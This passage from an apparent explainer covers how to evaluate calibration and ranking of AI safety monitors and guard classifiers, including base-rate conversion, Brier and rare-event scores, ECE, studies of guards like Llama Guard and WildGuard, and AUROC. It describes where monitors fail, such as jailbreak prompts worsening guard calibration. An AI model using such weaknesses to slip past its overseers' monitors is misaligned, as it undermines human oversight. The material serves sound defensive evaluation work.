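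### Converting scores to a new base rate

The same problem affects risk scores. If a monitor is calibrated on a balanced test set, nine in ten of the test cases that score 0.9 are harmful. In real traffic the proportion will be much lower, because there are far more harmless cases that might receive the same score.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for the new probability. In odds form, for a score *p* that is calibrated at base rate *b*, the probability *p*′ at a new base rate *b*′ is given by

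$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

As with flags, the odds of harm given a score are the base-rate odds multiplied by how much more often harmful cases receive that score than harmless ones do. Correcting a score for a new base rate therefore means dividing its odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones. A score of 0.9 on balanced data corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the odds become 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

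| Calibrated score on balanced data | Probability at 1 in 100 | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

When one case in 10,000 is harmful, any score that might interest a reviewer is above 0.99 on the original scale. A monitor that gives whole-number scores out of 100 can't separate these cases, because a score of 99 converts to about 1% and the next score, 100, stays at 100%.

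The conversion also magnifies small calibration errors. Suppose that 99% of the balanced test cases with a score of 0.999 are harmful. Most reliability diagrams would not visibly show the gap of 0.009. After conversion, though, the monitor's estimated chance of harm would be 9.1%, more than nine times the true frequency of 0.98%. A monitor can therefore look well calibrated on a balanced benchmark and still give badly wrong probabilities in use.

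Elkan considers balanced training data a reasonable choice when developers don't yet know the base rate, since they can convert the probabilities later.

### When the conversion fails

The formula assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless cases has changed, but that the scores within each group have the same distribution as before. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. The assumption is natural there if the researchers select people only by whether they have the disease, not by their symptoms.

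Designers of safety tests often select by "symptoms" too. They may include harmless prompts because they resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how malware works. Ordinary traffic contains many more requests about recipes and spreadsheets, so the false-positive rate may be lower in use than in the test. The monitor may also catch a smaller share of attacks in use, because real attackers have a reason to disguise their requests. If the monitor in the example flagged only 0.1% of ordinary harmless traffic but caught only 45% of real attacks, its precision would be 4.3%, almost five times the figure implied by the test results. With other departures from the test set, precision could just as easily be lower than that implied figure. The formula can't correct for these differences, because it uses only the score and the two base rates.

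It also needs the real base rate, which developers rarely know. Saerens and colleagues propose estimating it from unlabelled data. The developer averages the monitor's scores on the new cases, converts the scores using that average as the new base rate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

One test of the method used a neural network trained on artificial data, half from each of two classes. When one class made up 30% of the new data, the method's average estimate of its share was 33.0%. When the true share was 10%, the estimate was 14.7%, while an older method, which infers the true share from the share of cases that the classifier assigns to each class, gave 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the newer method's estimates still raised accuracy at the 10% share from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given.

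An error of a few percentage points is tolerable at 10% but hopeless at one in 10,000. The older method shows why most clearly. For a monitor, its estimate is

$$b = \frac{\text{share of cases flagged} - F}{H - F}$$

The monitor in the example flags 1.0089% of all cases. Nearly all of those flags are false positives, because harm is rare and the monitor flags 1% of harmless cases. If the developer had measured the false-positive rate as 0.9%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.12%, about twelve times the true rate. If they had measured it as 1.02%, the estimated base rate would be negative.

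### Why a tiny Brier score can mean nothing

The uncertainty term of the Brier score shrinks with the base rate, from 0.25 on balanced data to 0.0001 when one case in 10,000 is harmful. At that base rate, a monitor that gives every case a probability of zero scores 0.0001, even though it detects no harm. According to *Forecast verification*, the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill.

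Suppose the example monitor has only two scores, and that both are perfectly calibrated on the balanced test set. Flagged cases get 0.989 and the rest get 0.092. If the developer uses the same two scores at a base rate of one in 10,000, or recalibrates them first, the results are:

| | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10,000, same scores | 0.018 | −180 |
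| 1 in 10,000, recalibrated | 0.000099 | 0.008 |

When harm is rare, the same monitor outputs give a Brier score of 0.018, down from 0.050 on the test set, but still about 180 times worse than that of a monitor that always outputs zero. Recalibration lowers the Brier score to 0.000099, about 500 times better than on the test set, but the skill score is only a hundredth of its test-set value. The monitor's recall and false-positive rate are the same in all three rows.

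The skill score is the less misleading of the two numbers, but it also depends on the base rate. The monitor's skill score is only 0.008 even though its flags contain 90% of the harm. The score is low because even a flagged case has less than a 1% chance of being harmful, so the probabilities remain far from the outcomes. *Forecast verification* also warns that the skill score is unstable on small samples and that rarer events require larger ones.

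Finley's forecasts can be scored in the same way by treating a tornado forecast as a probability of 28% and a forecast of no tornado as 0.85%, the rates at which tornadoes followed each kind of forecast. Their Brier skill score is 0.14. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got the same number in 1884, long before Brier, by measuring how far forecasts and tornadoes coincided beyond chance. His measure and the Brier skill score are algebraically the same for any recalibrated yes-or-no forecast.

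Averaging Brier scores over several kinds of harm again obscures how a monitor handles the rare ones. Suppose half of a monitor's cases concern spam, with a base rate of 30%, and half concern biological weapons, with a base rate of one in 10,000. A monitor that always stated the base rate would score 0.21 on the spam cases and 0.0001 on the weapons cases. The combined score would be almost useless for judging how the monitor handles weapons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) raises a similar concern about language models that predict world events, namely that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

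### Scores for rare events

Meteorologists have designed several scores to avoid the accuracy trap. The table below applies them to Finley's forecasts and to the example monitor at three base rates. It also includes F1, which machine-learning researchers often report.

| | Finley | Monitor, 1 in 2 | Monitor, 1 in 100 | Monitor, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
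| Precision | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Critical success index | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.009 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.018 |
| Peirce skill score | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Symmetric version | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Gilbert himself proposed the critical success index in 1884, under another name. Stephenson, in a short history of the score, lists its reappearance as the "threat score" in 1949 and under its present name in 1975. It leaves out the correct negatives:

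$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

A monitor that never flags anything gets a CSI of 0, so it can't outscore other monitors the way a constant forecast of "no tornado" outscored Finley. F1 also leaves out correct negatives. It equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), so the two measures always give the same ranking of monitors tested on the same cases.

Both measures fall as harm becomes rarer, even if the monitor itself doesn't change. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss would have a critical success index of 0.33 on balanced data, far above the 0.009 that the example monitor gets when one case in 10,000 is harmful. Ebert and Milne object to both measures because the same value can be better than chance on one collection and worse than chance on another. Gilbert tried to fix this by subtracting the hits expected by chance, but that changes little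 when events are rare. Finley could expect fewer than two hits by chance, so the correction lowers his score only from 0.228 to 0.216.

The index also depends on what counts as one case, as does a monitor's false-positive rate. Curtis, a later critic, checked Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and got an index of 0.21 when he scored each district separately. When he included adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations, the index rose to 0.40.

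### The Peirce skill score

The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied to Finley in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction *i* of the forecasts, and that someone who knew nothing had made the rest, forecasting a tornado at random with some probability *g*. The hit rate would then be *i* + (1 − *i*)*g*, and the false-positive rate would be (1 − *i*)*g*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *i*, so the score is simply

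$$\text{Peirce skill score} = H - F$$

Finley's score of 0.52 means his record matches a mixture of 52% infallible forecasts and 48% guesses. MET's *Appendix C Verification Measures*, from the manual of a software package for verifying weather forecasts, also lists the score as the Hanssen-Kuipers discriminant and the true skill statistic. Doctors call it Youden's index.

The Peirce score stays at 0.89 whatever the mix of cases because it uses only recall and the false-positive rate. Always flagging and never flagging both score 0. Ebert and Milne argue that it is the only score in the forecasting literature suited to rare and severe events, partly because it penalizes misses more than false alarms. They compare two forecasters who each get 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 1 miss and 5 false alarms, and the second has 5 misses and 1 false alarm. Both are 98.8% accurate, but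 their Peirce scores are 0.82 and 0.50.

The size of that penalty depends on the base rate, though, not on how bad anyone judges the harm to be. Each miss lowers the Peirce score by one divided by the number of harmful cases, and each false alarm lowers it by one divided by the number of harmless cases. When one case in 10,000 is harmful, a miss therefore counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. If the example monitor lowered its threshold and caught one more harmful case but raised 9,000 more false alarms, its Peirce score would rise slightly, while the reviewers' workload would nearly double.

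CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that the Peirce score tends towards the hit rate when events are rare. This makes it a poor guide to differences between false-positive rates. A rival with the same recall as the example monitor might flag only 0.01% of harmless cases. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the rival's precision is 47% instead of 0.9%, but its Peirce score is 0.90 instead of 0.89.

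### The extremal dependence indices

Recall usually falls as forecasters turn to more extreme events. Almost any weather model can predict some rain, but few can predict exactly which afternoon will bring a cloudburst. Most scores therefore drift towards 0 or another uninformative value as the event becomes more extreme, and it is hard to tell a good system from a bad one. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, designed two scores that settle at an informative value instead. The simpler one is

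$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}$$

The index is 0 for random forecasts and has a maximum of 1. For very rare events, it describes how fast performance declines as the events become rarer. Ferro and Stephenson examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, where the index approached about two-thirds for the heaviest rain. At that value, making the event ten times rarer lowers recall by a little over a third, provided the forecaster always predicts as many events as occur.

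The indices also repair a flaw in an earlier measure, the extreme dependency score, which gave a perfect mark to anyone who forecast the event every time. But the simpler index still has a loophole. It equals 1 whenever there are no misses, even if the monitor flags half of all harmless cases. The symmetric version closes the loophole by adding terms for 1 − *H* and 1 − *F*:

$$\text{SEDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H - \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}{\ln F + \ln H + \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}$$

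This version is undefined if any of the four cells in the table is empty, which is a practical problem for monitors. For example, if a monitor catches all 20 harmful cases in a test, the symmetric index can't be calculated, although the simpler index gives a perfect score of 1.

Neither index measures precision. The example monitor scores 0.96 on the simpler index and the rival with the much lower false-positive rate scores 0.98, although the rival's precision is 53 times as high.

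Ferro and Stephenson distinguish two reasons why a base rate might fall. The sample may contain fewer events of the same kind, which leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. Or the definition of the event may change, say from 5 mm of rain to 20 mm, which makes the event harder to forecast. Their indices are mainly useful in the second situation. A developer faces the first when moving from a balanced test set to traffic with the same kinds of harmful and harmless cases, and there the Peirce score is as stable as their indices. The second arises when a developer narrows the target from any breach of policy to, for example, credible attempts to build a weapon.

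Ferro and Stephenson insist that forecasters adjust their thresholds before computing either index, so that they forecast as many events as occur. The example monitor flags 101 cases for every harmful case that occurs, so its developer would have to raise the threshold until it flagged only 100 cases in a million. The index measured at the old threshold cannot reliably predict how many of those 100 flagged cases would be harmful. If the index stayed constant as the threshold rose, 78 would be. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases instead followed two bell curves of equal width, with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate at the old threshold, only about 40 would be. To find out which is closer to the truth, the developer has to test the monitor at the higher threshold, where it flags fewer than one harmless case in 10,000.

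## How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

Studies that measure the calibration of safety classifiers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. A classifier that gives a prompt a 0.2 probability of harm labels it safe, with a confidence of 0.8. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct labels in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

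$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident in its labels for 800 cases and gets 90% of them right. For another 200 cases, it is 65% confident and gets 55% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points, so weighting each by its share of the cases gives an ECE of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6%. Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor.

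### What ECE leaves out

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well a classifier's confidence in its chosen label matches its accuracy, not how well its risk scores match the probability of harm. Risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a confidence of 0.9, so cases with either score go into the same bin. Suppose 1,000 cases score 0.9, of which 800 are harmful, and 1,000 score 0.1, of which none are. The classifier labels 80% of the first group and 100% of the second correctly, so its overall accuracy is 90%. This matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. Yet both risk scores are 0.1 too high, and an overseer who added up the scores would expect 1,000 harmful cases instead of 800.

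ECE depends on the choice of bins, as reliability diagrams do. The ECE of Monitor B, from the earlier example, is 1.8% with ten equal bins and 0.2% with five, because the wider bins group its confidences of 0.9 and 0.99 together. Both results look excellent, even though a score of 0.9 from this monitor means a 40% chance of harm. Only 2% of cases get the badly wrong scores, so the errors barely change the average. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), cites the argument that a low ECE puts no limit on downstream risk, because the pooled figure doesn't show where in the score range the errors lie.

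ECE also ignores resolution. Monitor A, which gave every transcript the base rate as its score, has an ECE of exactly zero.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

The first broad study was by Liu and colleagues, who tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. For the six models that can label prompts, average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On replies, all nine models averaged above the 10% line, with a range of 11.4% to 28.0%.

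Most of the models were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%, but two Aegis models from NVIDIA and MD-Judge, a reply classifier, did not.

The averages hide large differences between test sets. WildGuard had an ECE of 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. Some of this variation comes from the mix of harmful and safe cases in each set. All 239 prompts in the HarmBench set are harmful, so accuracy on it equals recall, and Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1% is possible only if it confidently called a large share of the prompts safe.

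Jailbreaks made calibration worse. WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% on plain HarmBench requests to 34.9% on a related set of jailbreak prompts, and Llama Guard 3's rose from 8.8% to 46.2%. Both were better calibrated on the replies to the jailbreaks, with an ECE of 13.1% for WildGuard and 20.8% for Llama Guard 3. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because an attack changes the prompt more than the reply.

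They also report that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts, and take this, alongside the ECE of 34.9%, as a sign that a guard can classify well while its confidence is unreliable. The two figures are hard to reconcile. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong, whatever the mix of cases. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. At least 21.5 of the 34.9 points would therefore have to come from underconfidence, and WildGuard would have to be underconfident on at least 43% of the prompts while labelling most of them correctly. Elsewhere, it was overconfident. The two figures may rest on different labels. Without an explanation, they are weak evidence for the claim, though it is true of some classifiers, as Monitor B shows.

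Two small experiments suggest where the miscalibration comes from. In the first, the prompt was a single space. WildGuard gave it a 99.5% probability of being safe, Llama Guard 75.5% and the stricter Aegis model only 29.4%, so these models favour one label even when there is no content to classify. In the second, Llama Guard 3 classified a blank reply. Its average probability of "safe" was 63% when the user's prompt was safe and 16% when it was unsafe, so the prompt affected the score for the reply.

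### Safety-Flag: low ECE, many misses

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose language models as moderators alongside dedicated guards. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each model answers (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it, and the probability of the chosen letter serves as its confidence. These are the results for the five models that Hu ranks, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters and much weaker than today's best models:

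| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Gemma 2 | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

A developer who chose a moderator by ECE alone would pick OLMo, which has the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harm. OLMo's ECE is low partly because its calibration errors on harmful and harmless items cancel when the two classes are pooled. Its ECE is 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, which average 0.187, but the pooled figure is only 0.127. The pooled figure can fall below the average only if the model is overconfident on one class and underconfident on the other within the same bins.

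Splitting calibration error by class is informative, but it doesn't cleanly measure calibration. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 100 items a score of 0.8, 80 of them are harmful. It labels all 100 harmful with 80% confidence, so its ECE is 0.2 on the harmful items, where it is always right, and 0.8 on the harmless ones, where it is always wrong. Llama's ECE of 0.730 on harmless items mainly reflects that it flags 85% of them.

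The scores also depend on arbitrary details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters so that (B) meant "flag", OLMo flagged 73% of the harmless items in one benchmark instead of 3%, and missed 2% of the harmful ones instead of 80%. A calibration result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested. All five models had a lower ECE when they wrote their confidence as a number from 1 to 10 than when Hu used the letter probabilities, with OLMo's falling to 0.040 and Llama's to 0.189. Outsiders can test only the written number for some newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu included for reference, because their letter probabilities are not available.

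The four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms and had a lower average ECE than the general-purpose models:

| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Aegis | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with fourteen. It may be following its own policy correctly in many of those cases, but its low false-alarm rate is little evidence of how well it handles harms outside that policy. Aegis and WildGuard have an advantage because their training data overlaps with two of the benchmarks. On the benchmarks without such overlap, the guards' ECE averaged 0.13.

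### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. The developer tunes the temperature *T*, which also appears in ShieldGemma's formula and divides the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. With the temperature *T* at 2, the new odds are the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1, and the score becomes 0.91. With *T* at 5, it becomes 0.71. The developer finds *T* by trying different values on a set of labelled cases and keeping the one with the best logarithmic score. The labels stay the same because no score crosses 0.5, and the ranking doesn't change either.

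Hu fitted *T* on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. The fitted *T* was above 1 for every general-purpose model, ranging from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At a *T* of 9.0, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Mistral, it fell from 0.198 to 0.035.

The gains were much smaller when Liu and colleagues fitted *T* on one benchmark, XSTest, and used it on all the others. Average ECE on prompts changed by between −2.2 and +0.1 percentage points. On replies, it fell by up to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident before. Liu and colleagues got better results when they fitted *T* on 100 examples from the same source as the test data. Hu also used examples from the same source, but more of them, which probably explains much of the difference between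 the studies. Developers can expect large gains only if they have labelled cases similar to those the monitor will classify.

Temperature scaling has limits even when *T* is well fitted. After scaling, Llama's ECE was 0.118, close to OLMo's original figure, but Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items. Scaling also can't lower a score of 0.9 to 0.4, as Monitor B needed, because it only multiplies the log odds by a positive constant and so can't move a score across 0.5. When harm is rare, the correct probability for most flagged cases is below 0.5, and correcting for the new base rate requires adding a constant to the log odds.

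### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration shifts the log odds and needs no labelled data. The developer first gives the model an input with no content, such as a space, and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For each real input, the developer divides each probability by its recorded value and rescales the results so they add up to one.

When the input is a space, Llama Guard gives probabilities of 0.755 for safe and 0.245 for unsafe. For a prompt with a risk score of 0.30, dividing the safe and unsafe probabilities by these values gives 0.70 / 0.755 = 0.93 and 0.30 / 0.245 = 1.22. The new risk score is 1.22 / (0.93 + 1.22) = 0.57, so the label changes from safe to unsafe. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change a guard's decisions.

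The method lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested, by between 0.2 and 2.9 percentage points. The reductions were larger on jailbreak prompts, where Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 46.2% to 36.3%. On replies to those jailbreaks, the method raised the same model's ECE of 20.8% to 33.2%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 8.8%.

WildGuard was the exception on prompts. The correction adjusts a classifier's scores so that an input with no content, such as a space, is rated equally likely to be safe or harmful. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 199 and raises a prompt's risk score from 1% to 67%.

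| Test set | Harmful prompts | WildGuard's ECE before | After contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Aegis | 65% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| XSTest | 44% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.7% | 18.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 33.8% | 58.7% |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 19.8% | 39.0% |

The correction looks nearly perfect on the sets where everything is harmful, but it roughly doubles the ECE on the two sets with the least harm. The method assumes that a blank message is as likely to be harmful as harmless. In real traffic a blank message is almost certainly harmless, so WildGuard's original 99.5% probability of harmlessness is closer to the truth than the 50% the method imposes.

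Developers can also improve calibration during training. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. In a test where the guard deferred cases when its confidence was low, it decided about three-quarters of all cases, compared with two-fifths without the penalty. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text, and found that this also improved their calibration.

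### Guards built for better probabilities

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard that computes its score differently. It is a masked diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides some of the words in a prompt and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first with the label "unsafe" attached and then with the label "safe". The score is the log-likelihood of the hidden words under "unsafe" minus their log-likelihood under "safe", and the logistic function turns it into a probability of harm. If the log-likelihood is −40 under "unsafe" and −42 under "safe", the score is 2 and the probability is 0.88.

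That last step assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If one text in 100 were harmful, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 7%. The assumption is explicit, so a developer who knows the actual base rate can use that instead.

The team compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks that it had kept out of LLaDA-Guard's training. These are the averages for five of them:

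| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best ECE, Brier score and logarithmic score. The paper mainly compares it with Qwen3Guard, a strong classifier with poor calibration, but Llama Guard 3 comes much closer to it on ECE. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, but it has the lowest average because its ECE is rarely very high. Llama Guard 4 has unremarkable ECE and Brier scores, but its logarithmic score is more than three times that of most rivals, which suggests that some of its errors are extremely confident. A second score is useful because it can reveal problems like this that ECE misses.

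Lek and colleagues measure such errors with an overconfident-error rate, the share of all cases that a guard labels wrongly with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had one of the lowest rates on this measure too, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher. The rate is easy to interpret, but it counts misses and false alarms together and shrinks when harm is rare. Monitor A's rate is only 1%, even though it mislabels every harmful transcript in the collection with more than 90% confidence.

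Different papers report different calibration errors for the same guard. Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation set and 14.5% on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues report 7.1% and 7.7%. The prompt template, the tokens that count as "safe" and "unsafe", and the bins can all change the result, so comparisons between guards are more reliable within one study than across studies.

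*ProbGuard*, which predicts whether an unfinished reply will end up unsafe, reports far lower errors. It uses the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first few steps of the reply. Averaged over three language models and three datasets, its Brier score was 79.6% lower than the best rival's and its ECE was 71.9% lower. The paper reports the best calibration in all nine model-dataset combinations, although in one of them ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 against 0.099).

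These figures can't be compared with ordinary Brier scores, because the researchers compared each prediction with the share of 16 sampled continuations that turned out unsafe, rather than with a single outcome of 0 or 1. If half of the continuations are unsafe, a prediction of 0.5 scores 0 on this measure but would score 0.25 on the usual one. The comparison also favours ProbGuard, which the researchers trained to predict this share, while guards such as Llama Guard 3 learned to label existing text.

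The shares come from another classifier, which mislabeled 5.8% of safe replies as unsafe in a test. At that error rate, it would put the average risk for ordinary traffic at nearly 6% even if every reply were harmless. ProbGuard's training prompts were also all harmful. Its scores may be a good measure of how often a model complies with harmful requests, but the study doesn't show that they work for ordinary requests.

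### From balanced benchmarks to real traffic

The Safety-Flag results allow a rough estimate of what happens to ECE when harm is rare. If the scores within each class stay the same and only 1% of items are harmful, a model's ECE is almost entirely its ECE on harmless items. The error rates also give the share of flags that would be correct:

| Model | ECE, half harmful | ECE, 1% harmful | Correct flags, 1% harmful |
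|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.127 | 0.06 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.168 | 0.26 | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.195 | 0.14 | 5% |
| Mistral | 0.197 | 0.32 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.368 | 0.72 | 1% |

ECE halves for OLMo and roughly doubles for Llama, and Gemma and Qwen swap ranks. OLMo would now pass the 10% test comfortably, but it would still miss 54% of harmful messages, and 95% of its flags would be wrong even though it assigns every flagged message a probability of harm above 0.5. A monitor could therefore have a low ECE in real traffic mostly because it is appropriately confident about harmless messages.

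The real change would be less simple, since ordinary harmless messages differ from those in safety benchmarks. Base rates can also rise. In an invented example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a wave of attacks raises the share of unsafe posts to 35%, and a previously well-calibrated moderation model starts to understate the risk.

Some experiments have tested safety monitors on unfamiliar data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied guardrails that judge an AI agent's replies by their similarity to other text. The researchers set the threshold so that none of 192 harmless replies raised an alert. On 192 new harmless replies, from different tasks and in different formats, the same threshold flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of another's. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was right. On datasets kept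 out of training, the best of them still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206, so adding a second model to check the first did not solve the problem.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns content moderation, where the classifier reads a prompt or a reply. Much less is known about the calibration of monitors that watch agents. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that look for misbehaviour such as sycophancy or breaches of permission, measures the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, neither of which requires a probability.

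### The missing decomposition

No published study appears to report Murphy's full decomposition of the Brier score into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty for a safety classifier. Lek and colleagues give Brier scores for 13 guards but don't decompose them. Prati and Johari discuss the three terms for classifiers in general. The nearest application is *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which computes miscalibration and resolution for the judgments of people who learned to recognise a type of blood cell with advice from an AI system.

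The error rates in *Safety-Flag* do allow a lower bound on resolution. Treat each model's output as just two groups, flagged and not flagged, and compare the frequency of harm in each with the base rate of one half. For Gemma, 77% of the flagged items and 9% of the others are harmful:

$$\text{resolution} \geq 0.60\,(0.77-0.5)^2 + 0.40\,(0.09-0.5)^2 \approx 0.11$$

The same calculation gives 0.09 for Qwen, 0.07 for Mistral, 0.04 for OLMo and 0.003 for Llama. The maximum on balanced data is 0.25. Gemma's flags have nearly three times the resolution of OLMo's, even though Gemma's ECE is higher. Temperature scaling reduced Gemma's ECE to 0.037. The true resolutions may be higher, because the scores can also separate cases within each group. Hu has released every model's score for every item, so anyone could compute the full decomposition without rerunning the models.

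## What does a good ranking score show?

Papers on activation probes commonly summarise a monitor's quality with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half.

Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a harmful case with a harmless one, and the harmful case has the higher score in five of them. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

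The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold past 0.9 catches one of the two harmful cases, so recall rises to 50%. The case at 0.6 is harmless and moves the curve right, to a false-positive rate of 33%. The case at 0.4 is harmful and raises recall to 100%, and the remaining harmless cases extend the curve to the right-hand edge. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 0.83. Random scores give a diagonal line and an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives an area of 1.

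### Two monitors with the same area

Two more invented monitors, C and D, each give only a high score or a low score. Monitor C gives the high score to 80.1% of harmful cases and 0.1% of harmless ones. Monitor D gives it to every harmful case, but also to 20% of harmless ones. The AUROC of a monitor with two scores is (1 + *H* − *F*) / 2, where *H* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, so both monitors have an AUROC of 0.90.

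If the false-positive rate has to stay below 20%, Monitor D's developer can flag only some of the cases with the high score, and has to pick them at random because they are all tied. The same goes for Monitor C's low scores once the developer has flagged all the high ones. This gives the following recall:

| False-positive rate | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.3% | 5% |
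| 5% | 81.1% | 25% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 100% |

Suppose 100 of a million cases are harmful. Monitor C gives high scores to 80 of the harmful cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, while Monitor D gives high scores to all 100 harmful cases and about 200,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers could check the cases flagged by Monitor C, but Monitor D flags too many. Monitor D could still be a good first stage in a cascade, because it misses no harmful cases and a second monitor that uses more compute could check the roughly 200,000 it flags.

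AUROC cannot distinguish the two because it weights all false-positive rates equally. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the graph's width, so perfect recall there adds only 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor could have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%.

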